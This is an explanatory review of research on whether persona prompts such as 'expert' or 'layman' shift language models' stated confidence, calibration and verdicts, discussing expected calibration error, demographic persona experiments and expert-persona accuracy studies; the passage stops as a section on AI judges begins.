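# Do language models take on the judgment biases of the personalities they are told to play?

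## What is claimed and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Before giving it a task, a user can write a persona prompt, which tells the model who to be, such as a physicist, a schoolchild, or an investor who cannot bear to lose money. Companies use persona prompts to give their chatbots a particular manner, social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents, and engineers use them to set up automatic graders. All of them have reason to ask what else the persona changes in the model's answers. People expect an overconfident person to give overconfident answers and an anxious person to hedge, but a model playing either one may or may not do the same.

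Suppose a language model is given a college physics question that asks what fraction of a uniform solid disk's kinetic energy is rotational when it rolls down a slope without slipping. (The answer is one third.) The model gets the question twice, once after the words "You are an expert" and once after "You are a layman", and each time it is also asked how likely its answer is to be right. A human expert would probably solve the problem and feel sure, while a human layman would probably guess and know it was a guess. The model, however, has the same knowledge of rolling disks both times. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on three models from 2024, with ten questions at a time. The models' estimated scores were high for the expert and low for the layman, but the share of right answers stayed about the same.

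### The default character and the others

In most chat products, the persona prompt is part of the system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer that comes before the user's first message. It can also go at the top of an ordinary message, right above the questions.

A model with no persona prompt still has a kind of character. It is first trained on a huge body of text by many authors. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a program that can play many characters because it can predict what each might say. Developers then use post-training, which may include practice on curated conversations and rewards based on human ratings, to teach the model to play one character, the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. It reports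 the view that post-training pieces the assistant together from fragments of many such speakers. That view is a hypothesis, but it matters for every experiment on the subject, because a model with no persona prompt is already in its usual role, and a persona prompt is an instruction to swap that role for another.

A model told to play a character may adopt it only partly. Lu and colleagues gave three models system prompts for 275 roles and had another model judge whether each reply played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. When the role was close to the assistant's own work, the models typically kept presenting themselves as language models while still doing the job, such as offering legal advice when told to play a lawyer. Giving a model a persona prompt therefore doesn't establish that it took on the character, which has to be checked separately.

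### Wording, confidence, verdict

Hardly anyone disputes that such a prompt changes something in the output. The claims about what it changes differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that a personality changes a model's wording. A model playing an anxious character writes "I'm afraid I may have this wrong" and then gives the same answer it would have given anyway. A stronger claim is that the personality changes stated confidence, the certainty a model reports in words or numbers when asked. The anxious character puts its chance of being right at 50 percent, where the plain assistant would have put it at 80. The strongest claim is that the personality changes the verdict, meaning the answer, score or decision. For example, a model playing a layman gets the rolling disk problem wrong, or one playing an anxious grader marks an essay down.

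Which of these is true matters in practice. Readers can allow for a confident tone. But suppose a hospital system forwards every low-confidence answer to a doctor. If the job title given to the model changes its confidence figure, the system can't correct for that, because it relies on the figure alone. And if the character changes the model's verdicts, the choice of character affects the decision even when nobody reads the prose. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models with investor personalities trade a stock over several months, leaves the models' written reasons out of the scoring because a model can sound like a given investor without trading like one.

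A shift in a model's judgments towards the bias that people expect of its assigned character may be called role-personality mimicry. Only a shift in that direction counts, so a model that becomes erratic when told it is overconfident has changed its judgments without mimicking an overconfident person.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Telling a model to be "overconfident" is ambiguous because psychologists have used the word for three different things, as Moore and Healy showed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five items right on a ten-item quiz but got three. Overplacement is an unjustified belief that you did better than other people, as when a student guesses that she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate.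 For example, when people answer a series of questions, such as the length of the Nile, with ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the true values, the ranges contain them less than half the time.

These need not occur together, and the first two, overestimation and overplacement, often move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially when they are guessing about others. Suppose everybody expects to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be easy and everybody gets nine. A typical student might guess eight for herself and seven for the others, so she underestimates her score but overplaces herself. On a hard quiz where everybody gets two, she might guess three for herself and four for the others, so she overestimates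 her score but underplaces herself.

Two lessons carry over to language models. First, difficulty alone can turn underconfidence into overconfidence, so an expert and a layman must be compared on the same questions. Second, in most studies of overestimation, participants give a probability of being right after each item. Moore and Healy object that this confuses overrating your performance with overrating the precision of your knowledge, because being too sure that you got one item right is both. Asking for an estimated score over a set of items reduces the confusion, and Xu and colleagues follow that advice with their sets of ten. In much of the other work on models, researchers measure confidence item by item, so the "overconfidence" they report is a mixture of the two.

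### Stated confidence, token probability and calibration

There are two common ways to get a confidence figure from a model, and they can give different results. One is to ask the model how confident it is. Its reply, such as "90 percent", is generated text, which the model predicts from all the text before it, including the persona prompt. By default, models tend to give figures between 80 and 100 percent, as Xu and colleagues note from earlier studies. This narrow range leaves little room to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

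The other way is to read off the probability that the model assigns to the answer. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a raw score. On a multiple-choice question the scores of the option letters turn into probabilities by a formula that Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, take as their definition of confidence:

$$P(r \mid C) = \frac{\exp(z_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(z_{r'})}$$

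Here *C* is the whole text before the answer, *z_r* is the raw score of option *r*, and the sum runs over all the options. If four options have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities, called token probabilities, are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. Because *C* includes the persona prompt, a character description can change both the token probability and the figure the model states, so the token probability should not be treated as the model's real opinion. An experiment that records both can at least show whether the description changed only the stated figure. Researchers cannot see token probabilities for many commercial models, which is one reason they so often ask the model for a figure instead.

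Either figure is only as good as its agreement with the facts. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

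$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*B_m* is the set of answers in bin *m*, |*B_m*| is the number of answers in that set, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence.

An invented example shows how the formula works and a weakness in it that matters for persona experiments. A model answers ten questions and gets four of the five easier ones and two of the five harder ones right, for a total of six. It gives the same answers under every persona description, and only its confidence changes.

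| Description | Confidence on the easier five (80% right) | Confidence on the harder five (40% right) | Average confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | +15 points | 15 points |
| Expert | 100% | 80% | +30 points | 30 points |
| Layman | 60% | 30% | −15 points | 15 points |

Without a description, the gaps are 10 points in one bin and 20 in the other. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 5 + 10 = 15 points. With the expert description, the error is 10 + 20 = 30 points. With the layman description, the gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the error is 15 again. Judged by this error alone, the layman description seems to have no effect, although it turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one. The formula uses absolute values, which discard the direction of the gaps, so testing for mimicry also requires the signed difference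 between average confidence and accuracy. Xu and colleagues also warn that the error depends on where one draws the bins, since gaps in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "overconfidence". *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model overconfident when it is highly certain of a wrong answer, and underconfident when it has little certainty in a right one. It is sensible to want fewer such cases, but even a perfectly calibrated judge can produce them. A judge who is 80 percent sure of every answer, and is right 80 percent of the time, would look overconfident by this measure whenever it was wrong, though it is not overconfident in Moore and Healy's sense.

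### The minimal experiment

A simple test for mimicry gives the model the same fixed set of items first with no character description, then with a description of one character, and then with a description of the opposite character. The rest of the prompt stays the same. Researchers repeat the whole procedure several times and score the model's answers separately from its confidence.

Chen and colleagues' study comes close to this pattern. Their models read a search query and a document, grade the document's relevance from 0 to 3, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model does this under eleven conditions: a high and a low version of each of the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), plus a default with no assigned personality. The study compares the models' answers with human grades for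 the same documents.

The no-persona baseline is needed to tell whether the expert description inflates confidence or the layman description deflates it. Comparing the two personas alone would show only that the expert is surer than the layman. Wang and colleagues build their baseline by deleting the character and keeping the same task instructions, market data, model settings and number of runs. The baseline is itself a role, so its wording could matter too. Lu and colleagues sensibly sampled the default assistant under four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

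Testing opposite characters helps show whether the content of a description matters, since any extra sentence might change the output. If "expert" and "layman" both lower confidence by ten points, the effect probably comes from adding a description, whatever it says. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues test two more descriptions of each personality that mean the same thing, to see whether changing the character matters more than changing the phrasing.

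Each prompt has to be run several times because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different answers. The number of runs limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Wang and colleagues compare five runs with a personality against five without, using a permutation test. The test pools the ten runs, splits them into two groups of five in every possible way, and counts how often a split yields a difference at least as large as the real one. There are 252 splits, and swapping the two groups leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 252, or about 0.008. With three runs on each side it would be 2 in 20, or 0.1, so no effect, however large, could pass the customary threshold of 0.05. Some researchers switch the randomness off instead. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Same Claim, Different Judgment*,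 a study of how investor personalities affect verdicts on financial rumours. This removes most of the noise, but it doesn't show how often the model would give the same answer with the randomness on.

Accuracy alone is not enough even for scoring the verdicts. A model can get six of ten questions right both as an expert and as a layman, yet change its answer on several of them. The results should therefore also include the number of changed answers.

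The results would support mimicry if the two characters moved the judgments to opposite sides of the baseline, or at least clearly apart, each in the direction people expect of that character, and by more than reruns and rewordings do. If only the confidence figures move this way, the results support the claim about stated confidence but not the claim about verdicts, which requires the answers themselves to move in the expected direction. The expected change must also be countable. Wang and colleagues, for example, check whether the overconfident trader buys and sells more than the baseline, and whether the loss-averse trader is more likely to do nothing after a loss.

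They also require that the difference not come from a model that has reduced the character to a single action. Suppose a model playing the overconfident trader buys every day, whatever the news. Its runs would agree with each other and differ from the baseline in the expected direction. I would still call that mimicry of a kind, but of a caricature, and it gives no reason to expect that the model weighs evidence as an overconfident person would.

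A difference no larger than that between two runs of the same prompt would count against mimicry, as would a shift in the same direction under opposite characters or a shift in the wrong direction for the character. A fall in accuracy does not settle the matter by itself. Liu and colleagues measure bias as the absolute difference in F1 between runs with and without the character. F1 combines how many items of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. This measure can show that a description changed performance, but not that the model came to resemble the character. The signed averages they also report indicate only whether performance rose or fell.

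Even if a model clearly took on the biases of its assigned personality, we would not know whether it was following the instruction to play a part or had no settled judgment for the description to replace.

### Two things called herd behaviour

The phrase "herd behaviour" often comes up in searches for this effect and can be confusing. In economics, herding means following the choices of others against one's own information, and most work on language models uses the term in that sense. Cho and colleagues ask a model a multiple-choice question, show it the answer of a supposed peer, ask again, and count how often the model changes its answer. The model switched about 3 percent of the time when the peer agreed with it, and 48 percent of the time when the peer chose the option the model had ranked second. *Fin-Bias* (2026) likewise uses "LLM herding" for models that follow an analyst's rating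 when it appears in the report they are reading.

A model that turns cautious because the prompt calls it a nervous retail investor is conforming to a stereotype rather than following a peer, and the prompt may contain no other opinion to follow. One could loosely call this herd behavior, since the model joins nervous investors as people imagine them, but this use of the term has no evident source in the research. The closest is a remark by Liu and colleagues that "herd behavior can constrain the judgment ability of LLMs". In context, the phrase refers to one of five personalities they write into their prompts, an investor who goes along with the crowd. It does not mean conforming to a stereotype in general, since their overconfident investor would be an equally good example of that.

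Their prompts also show how easily a character's disposition gets mixed with information about the situation. The explicit version describes the herding investor as someone who readily follows others and who notices many people online discussing the same stock. A changed verdict could therefore come from the disposition to follow others or from the information that many people are discussing the stock. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the two easier to distinguish. It gives simulated traders a disposition to herd and, at intervals, tells them how many traders are actually using each style. It then compares them with traders who lack that disposition, to test whether the herders switch to the majority's style on weaker evidence. The models mostly did not adopt the disposition effectively and kept making decisions based on performance.

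A model can also copy a human bias without being given a character to play or a peer to follow. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, and added that people had been found to prefer 11 units of one to 12 units of the other. Asked for their own choices, the models leaned towards the currency that people liked, though less so as doing so meant giving up more units. They leaned the same way when told that people prefer 12 units of the one to 11 of the other, which reveals no preference between the currencies because anyone would choose the larger amount. A persona prompt that spells out a bias, such as one for an investor who hates losses, contains a similar report of how people behave, so a model might copy the reported behavior without taking on the character.

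## How described expertise and identity change stated confidence

Xu and colleagues provide the main evidence that calling someone an expert or a layman changes a model's stated confidence but not its accuracy. Their three main models were Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The prompts differ between experiments in whose score the models had to estimate, which affects how much the result shows about role-playing.

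The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The hardest came from GPQA, a set of questions written by people who held a PhD or were working towards one. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' word choice, so there is no random variation in the answers to compare an effect with.

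### Estimating a score before answering

Most researchers who measure a model's confidence ask for it together with the answer. Xu and colleagues ask for the two separately, using a three-step method they call Answer-Free Confidence Estimation.

1. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering any of them.
2. In a separate prompt, the model reads the same ten questions and gives only the letter of the option it chooses for each.
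3. The researchers divide the estimate by ten to get a confidence level, and compare it with the share of right answers.

An estimate of 8 followed by six right answers means 80 percent confidence and 60 percent accuracy.

The researchers tested this against five other methods. In the ordinary one, the model answers a single question and says how confident it is. In a quiz-like prompt, the model answers ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply. This is the fairest comparison because it also produces a score out of ten. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, over the nine combinations of subject and level.

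| Model | One question, answer and confidence together | Ten questions, answers and estimate together | Answer-Free Confidence Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 points | 17.9 points | 13.2 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 points | 38.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 points | 24.7 points | 14.5 points |

These averages come from the nine separate results for each model, because Xu and colleagues' column of averages swaps Claude and GPT-4o. The 58.4 percent reduction they report for GPT-4o is Claude's, and GPT-4o's was 43 percent.

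Most of the improvement came on hard questions, where the models had been far too confident. On the GPQA chemistry questions, GPT-4o estimated 69 percent and got 39 percent right when it answered and estimated together, but estimated 51 percent and got 38 percent right when it estimated separately. On easy questions, the method could make calibration worse. Llama answered 90 percent of the college biology questions correctly with both methods, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 points with the ordinary method to 17.1 with the new one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

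Something similar happened with 100 short factual questions that offered no options to choose from. Under the ordinary method GPT-4o was 87 percent confident and 31 percent right. Under the new one it was 25 percent confident and 36 percent right, so it went from wild overconfidence to moderate underconfidence. (Xu and colleagues give a calibration error of 6 points for the second case. One of these figures must be wrong, since the error can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, here 11 points.)

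Xu and colleagues suggest that estimating confidence first helps because producing the answers otherwise dominates the process and the model falls back on a typical high figure, though they call the mechanism unclear. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how to train models to give better confidence figures, points out that before answering, a model can only estimate whether it will solve a question of this kind, while afterwards it can estimate whether its particular answer is right.

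On that account, a model's confidence should be better calibrated after it answers than before, because it has more information by then. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in nearly all settings, using 1,800 questions in each domain. The improvement was generally modest and was largest in mathematics. This result conflicts with the idea that answering makes the estimate worse.

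The two results may differ because models are more confident in an answer when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by presenting the same answer once as the model's and once as the user's, and concludes that models overrate their own. That bias could outweigh the benefit of seeing the answer in some models and not in others. So far, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation appears to have worked on hard questions for a few models from 2024, which is too little evidence to expect the same gain elsewhere.

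In the persona experiments, a model that estimates its score without answering has only the questions and the persona description to go on. It has no unfinished calculation that might lower its estimate as an expert, or convincing derivation that might raise its estimate as a layman. The description may well have more influence than it would in an ordinary conversation, an effect that Xu and colleagues do not discuss.

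### The layman called A

In the first persona experiment, the model answered ten questions after an instruction such as "You are a layman". In the next prompt, according to the template that Xu and colleagues print, the model had to estimate how many questions somebody called A could answer, rather than how many it could answer in its assigned role. The template describes A as a layman, an expert in the subject, or a randomly chosen person.

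The difference matters for mimicry because someone who isn't playing any part would also expect a layman to do badly at college physics. A low estimate for A can therefore reflect an ordinary and probably correct belief about laymen. If a model playing the layman gave a low estimate for its own answers, that would show that the character had affected its confidence. Xu and colleagues describe their experiment as the second kind, but the printed prompt fits the first.

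They summarize the results in an overplacement score:

$$\text{score} = (\mathrm{conf}_{\text{others}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{others}}) - (\mathrm{conf}_{\text{self}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{self}})$$

The first bracket is the estimate for the expert, layman or random person minus the share of questions the model got right in that role. The second is the model's estimate for itself minus the share it got right without a role. All three models had clearly positive scores for the expert and clearly negative scores for the layman. For the random person, Llama and GPT-4o had negative scores, and Claude's was close to zero.

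Moore and Healy define overplacement as a person's estimate of their own score minus their estimate of other people's scores, minus their real lead over those people. Xu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their measure has the opposite sign, and a positive value means underplacement. In the invented example below, a model gets six out of ten questions right in every role.

| | Expert | Layman |
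|---|---|---|
| Estimate for that person | 9 | 4 |
| Right answers in that role | 6 | 6 |
| The model's estimate for itself | 7 | 7 |
| Its right answers without a role | 6 | 6 |
| Score as Xu and colleagues define it | (9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = +2 | (4 − 6) − (7 − 6) = −3 |
| Overplacement in Moore and Healy's sense | (7 − 9) − (6 − 6) = −2 | (7 − 4) − (6 − 6) = +3 |

Xu and colleagues would say that this model shows overplacement towards the expert. In the psychology of overconfidence, the same result would be called underplacement, because the model did as well as the "expert" but its estimate of its own score was two questions lower. Readers who assume the psychological meaning will therefore read the results backwards.

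A deeper problem is that the score treats the model's own answers in the layman role as the layman's, though no layman took the test. Suppose real laymen would get three of the ten questions right. Then the estimate of 4 in the example is one too high, as is the model's estimate for itself, and the score is (4 − 3) − (7 − 6) = 0. The apparent bias of −3 disappears even though the model's behavior is the same. So the score shows that the estimates change with the description while the answers don't, but not that the estimates are wrong about the people described.

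Research on people suggests something similar. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) replicates an experiment in which people bet on their own performance. It reports that people's usual errors in judging how they rank against others on easy and hard tasks shrink when they learn how the comparison group did. The word "layman" gives a model crude information about a comparison group, so a model that lowers its estimate after reading it may be using the prompt sensibly.

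*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compares a model playing a beginner with real beginners, on a different task and with a newer model, GPT-4.1. It uses recordings of ten students who spoke their thoughts aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software, 630 steps in all. In one task, the model played a novice student and produced the student's next remark. It tended to write polished, nearly complete solutions. After a student had said only "Two atoms", for example, it began laying out the problem step by step and reconstructed the whole solution.

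In another task, GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a student would get the next step right. Students did so about 36 percent of the time, but the model's average estimate was 69 percent when it saw only the student's latest remark and 83 percent when it also saw the problem and the student's earlier attempts. Its estimates hardly distinguished the steps that students got right from those they got wrong. Borchers and colleagues attribute this to training data full of expert solutions, which seldom include a learner's hesitation and mistakes.

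This result is compatible with the low estimates for laymen in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because the two studies used different standards. Xu and colleagues compared the estimate for a layman with the score of a language model, which is good at exams. Borchers and colleagues compared the estimate for a novice with the record of actual novices. An estimate can be too low for the model but too high for a real novice. To tell whether Xu and colleagues' estimates are too low or too high for real laymen, we would need to know how real laymen do on the same questions.

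### Race, gender and age

The second persona experiment is a better test of mimicry because both prompts address the model as "you". Xu and colleagues told the model that it was, for example, an Asian female aged 25–39, then had it answer ten questions in one prompt and estimate its own score in another. The personas drew on four races (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and four age groups (18–24, 25–39, 40–54 and 55 or over), for 48 possible combinations. The researchers measured average confidence minus accuracy.

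Llama and Claude were underconfident in every group. Their accuracy varied little across groups, so most of the variation in underconfidence came from their confidence estimates. Both gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, and estimates at least as high for non-binary people as for men. They also gave lower estimates when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for ages in between. Many people would expect differences in these directions from stereotypes about confident men and competent middle age.

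The results for race are harder to fit to a stereotype. Llama was most underconfident as an Asian person, and Claude as a White or an Asian person. Underconfidence in the Asian persona is the opposite of what we would expect if the models followed the stereotype that Asian students excel at science, but it fits a stereotype of Asian modesty. Xu and colleagues don't settle which to expect, because their introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others and their conclusion says it makes models underconfident. The results would count as evidence of mimicry only if the expected direction had been fixed before anyone looked at them, and it evidently wasn't.

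Unlike the other main models, GPT-4o had nearly the same gap between confidence and accuracy for all three genders, and the gap varied only slightly with race and age. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of progress against bias. Yet GPT-4o's confidence had shifted as readily as the other two models' in response to the words "expert" and "layman". One explanation is that its developers had trained it to disregard race and gender, but not expertise, which does affect physics scores. Another is that the prompt changed from A to "you", since GPT-4o might predict a weak score for someone else without lowering its estimate for itself. Both the kind of description and the person described changed between the two experiments, so they can't show which explanation is right.

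The size of these effects is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues present them in charts, without a table of values, and did not repeat runs to measure noise. Their checks on GPT-4o without a persona give some idea of how much its estimates change with the way questions are presented. Putting the questions in random order changed its average estimate for a subject by up to 5 points. Giving it five questions at a time instead of ten changed the average by up to 9 points, usually upwards. They did not run these checks on Llama or Claude, the models with the larger demographic differences. A gap of a few points between two age groups could therefore be noise, but the gap between expert and layman, which Xu and colleagues call substantial, is more likely to be real.

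Results from four further models add little evidence about stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B had large gaps between confidence and accuracy in all demographic groups, which Xu and colleagues interpret as greater demographic bias. But a gap that is equally large for every group shows only that the model is badly calibrated, because a stereotype would appear as a difference between groups.

Both persona experiments measured confidence with Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the method reduces persona effects, and they found shifts even while using it. Testing this would require running the same personas with an ordinary prompt as well and comparing how much the estimates differ under each method. If the persona description does have more influence when the model has no answers to look at, the method could even increase the shifts.

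### Whether an expert role brings expert knowledge

A model's higher confidence in an expert role would be harmless if the role also improved its answers. Many prompt writers assume that it does, and "You are an expert in" is among the most common ways to begin a prompt.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 personas to seven models and compared them with 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant" and with no persona. Models given an expert persona did better in that expert's field than models given other personas, but not reliably better than models given none. Some descriptions did affect accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, the best and worst personas for GPT-3.5 were almost 39 points apart, and on MMLU, average accuracy across the models rose with the persona's level of education.

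*Principled Personas*, a follow-up by Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), covered nine models and 27 tasks. An expert role did no significant harm in 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Telling a model irrelevant details, such as its name or favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in some cases. Experiments on expertise should therefore compare the expert description with an irrelevant one as well as an opposite one.

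Two 2026 studies retested expert personas on multiple-choice questions and got different results. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with a minimal description and to 66.3 percent with a long one. They suggest that the description shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. In one of their examples, a small Mistral model is asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it notes that only one of the 36 outcomes falls short and answers 35/36. When told to be a mathematician, it makes the mistake of adding 3 and 6 to get 9 outcomes.

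Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, found that asking a model to answer as an expert in the subject raised scores slightly, but only in larger models. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and two older small models. With an English prompt, the smallest Qwen3 model went from 75.6 to 75.4 percent on MMLU, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from 84.1 to 85.6 percent. The largest model gained 1.8 points on a re-checked version of the test. It still did worse in 14 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

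The two studies also disagree about length. Hu and colleagues found that models did worse with longer descriptions. Zhuang and colleagues found that richer descriptions reversed much of the loss in their smallest model, and in college physics a 7 percent loss disappeared. But they had chosen subjects where the simple description did badly. Some of those results were probably due to chance, so a second try with any other wording would tend to look better. Hu and colleagues' finding doesn't have this weakness, but it comes mostly from small, older models.

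Hu and colleagues also tested two models whose training included worked solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Any persona improved these models' answers to reasoning, coding and science questions, and an expert in the right field helped less than a random persona. The extra text seems to have prompted the models to reason at greater length, an effect that anyone testing only the matching expert could mistake for a benefit of expertise.

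An accuracy gain of 1.8 points justifies little extra confidence, since it amounts to less than one fifth of a question in a set of ten. If a model playing an expert raises its estimate of its score by even one question, its confidence has risen more than five times as much as its accuracy. In models that become less accurate in the role, any rise in confidence makes calibration worse, unless the model was underconfident to begin with.

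### Answers that look more expert

Multiple-choice tests leave out much of what people want from an expert role. When a user asks for advice "as a cardiologist", the answer is several paragraphs long, and the role can make it more thorough, harder to read or less faithful to the request without changing how correct it is.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They compared four conditions: no role, a general instruction to be an expert, and two methods of choosing one of 38 detailed roles to suit the question. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition they came from. With the better of the two selection methods, the grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from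 4.05 to 4.01. The average over all six criteria hardly changed, so looking only at the average would miss the larger changes in expertise and clarity.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. Assigning a role slightly improved answers when people wanted advice, such as what to do about chest pain on the stairs, but worsened them when people wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Xiao and colleagues observed that answers given in a role were longer and had more caveats and technical terms. Graders may mistake these features for depth, so part of the measured gain in expertise could come from answers merely sounding more expert.

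The most recent study, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and then a substantial task. They wrote each task in two otherwise identical versions, with and without the role, and added requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. Another model then played the user for up to five rounds. The table shows how adding the role changed the results for five of the eight models, on a 100-point scale.

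| Model | Depth of expertise | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |

The gain in depth was large for all the Qwen models but statistically indistinguishable from zero for Claude and Llama. Judges from other companies graded a sample of the answers and confirmed the overall gain, which remained after the researchers controlled for answer length. A role can apparently bring out relevant material that the model would otherwise leave out. In one example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request for code that predicts sepsis turned a generic pipeline into one with methods for rare cases and warnings about giving fluids to patients with brain injuries.

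But bringing out more material did not reliably make the answers more correct. By the main judge's grades, content became more correct for most models and less correct for Claude, but the overall direction changed when other judges did the grading. Ji and colleagues sensibly treat the result as specific to their main judge. The evidence that roles made models worse at following instructions is much stronger, because a program checked compliance and the decline appeared in all eight models. GPT-5.4 met all of a prompt's requirements 78 percent of the time without a role and 58 percent with one. Compliance fell more for requirements about the text's content than for those about its format.

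Of the features measured, unsupported specifics bear most directly on confidence. Ji and colleagues counted statistics, citations, named institutions and similar details that an answer asserts without basis in the conversation. They did not check whether the details were false. Most models produced slightly more of these details when given a role, though GPT-5.4 produced slightly fewer. The increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of the answers, so roles seem to add unsupported details by making answers longer. Among 321 such cases from the largest Qwen model in a role, about a third involved statistics and a quarter involved names of people or institutions.

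Readers still see the extra details in a longer answer, whatever caused them. Someone who sees an exact percentage and the name of a hospital will probably trust the answer more, even if the model never states a confidence figure. An expert role could therefore make an answer seem more certain in a way that Xu and colleagues' experiment could not detect, because it used single-letter answers and scores out of ten. Ji and colleagues did not measure readers' trust, so this effect on readers is a conjecture.

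### Confidence in the models of 2026

No one seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' comparison of experts and laymen on models released in 2026. Ji and colleagues used such models but did not ask how confident they were. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration, asks current models for their confidence but gives them no personas. Some of them were much better calibrated than the models Xu and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76 percent of the questions right with a calibration error of 6.9 points, and GPT-5 did about as well. Xu and colleagues' models had errors of 23 to 33 points under the ordinary method, though the comparison is loose because the questions were different. Not every new model has improved, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 55 percent right with an error of 34 points.

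Better calibration without a persona could make a model either less or more responsive to one. The model may rely on its ability to tell hard questions from easy ones and ignore the description. Or it may be better at working out what a layman would know, and so give lower confidence figures for a layman than an older model did. Researchers could repeat the experiment cheaply. Under every description, they should ask the model how confident it is in its own answers and, separately, what score a real expert or layman would get. Readers could then tell a change in the model's own confidence from a prediction about somebody else.

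*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) offers a loose parallel in more recent small models, which were trained on a character's reactions instead of reading a description of the character. For one of the beliefs studied, stated confidence fell by between 1.4 and 2.5 points on a nine-point scale in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Accuracy on factual questions fell by 1.5 to 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. This resembles Xu and colleagues' results, in which confidence changed and factual knowledge stayed roughly the same.

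However, the same models' accuracy on questions about social situations fell by 8 to 14 points. A change of character may not affect a model's answer to a factual question, such as the energy of a rolling disk, because the model has learned one answer to it, while a judgment about people leaves more room for the character's outlook. Grading also leaves such room, so the verdicts in Chen and colleagues' test of personality traits in AI judges are more open to the character's influence than answers to exam questions are.

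## How personality traits change the verdicts of AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades work, and the grade is its verdict. Its prompt contains the item to be graded (such as an essay or a search result), a scale that explains what each grade means, and an instruction to reply with a grade. Developers use AI judges to score chatbots' answers, mark essays and build the test collections used to evaluate search engines, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. If a persona prompt changes the verdict, an essay scores higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its quality.

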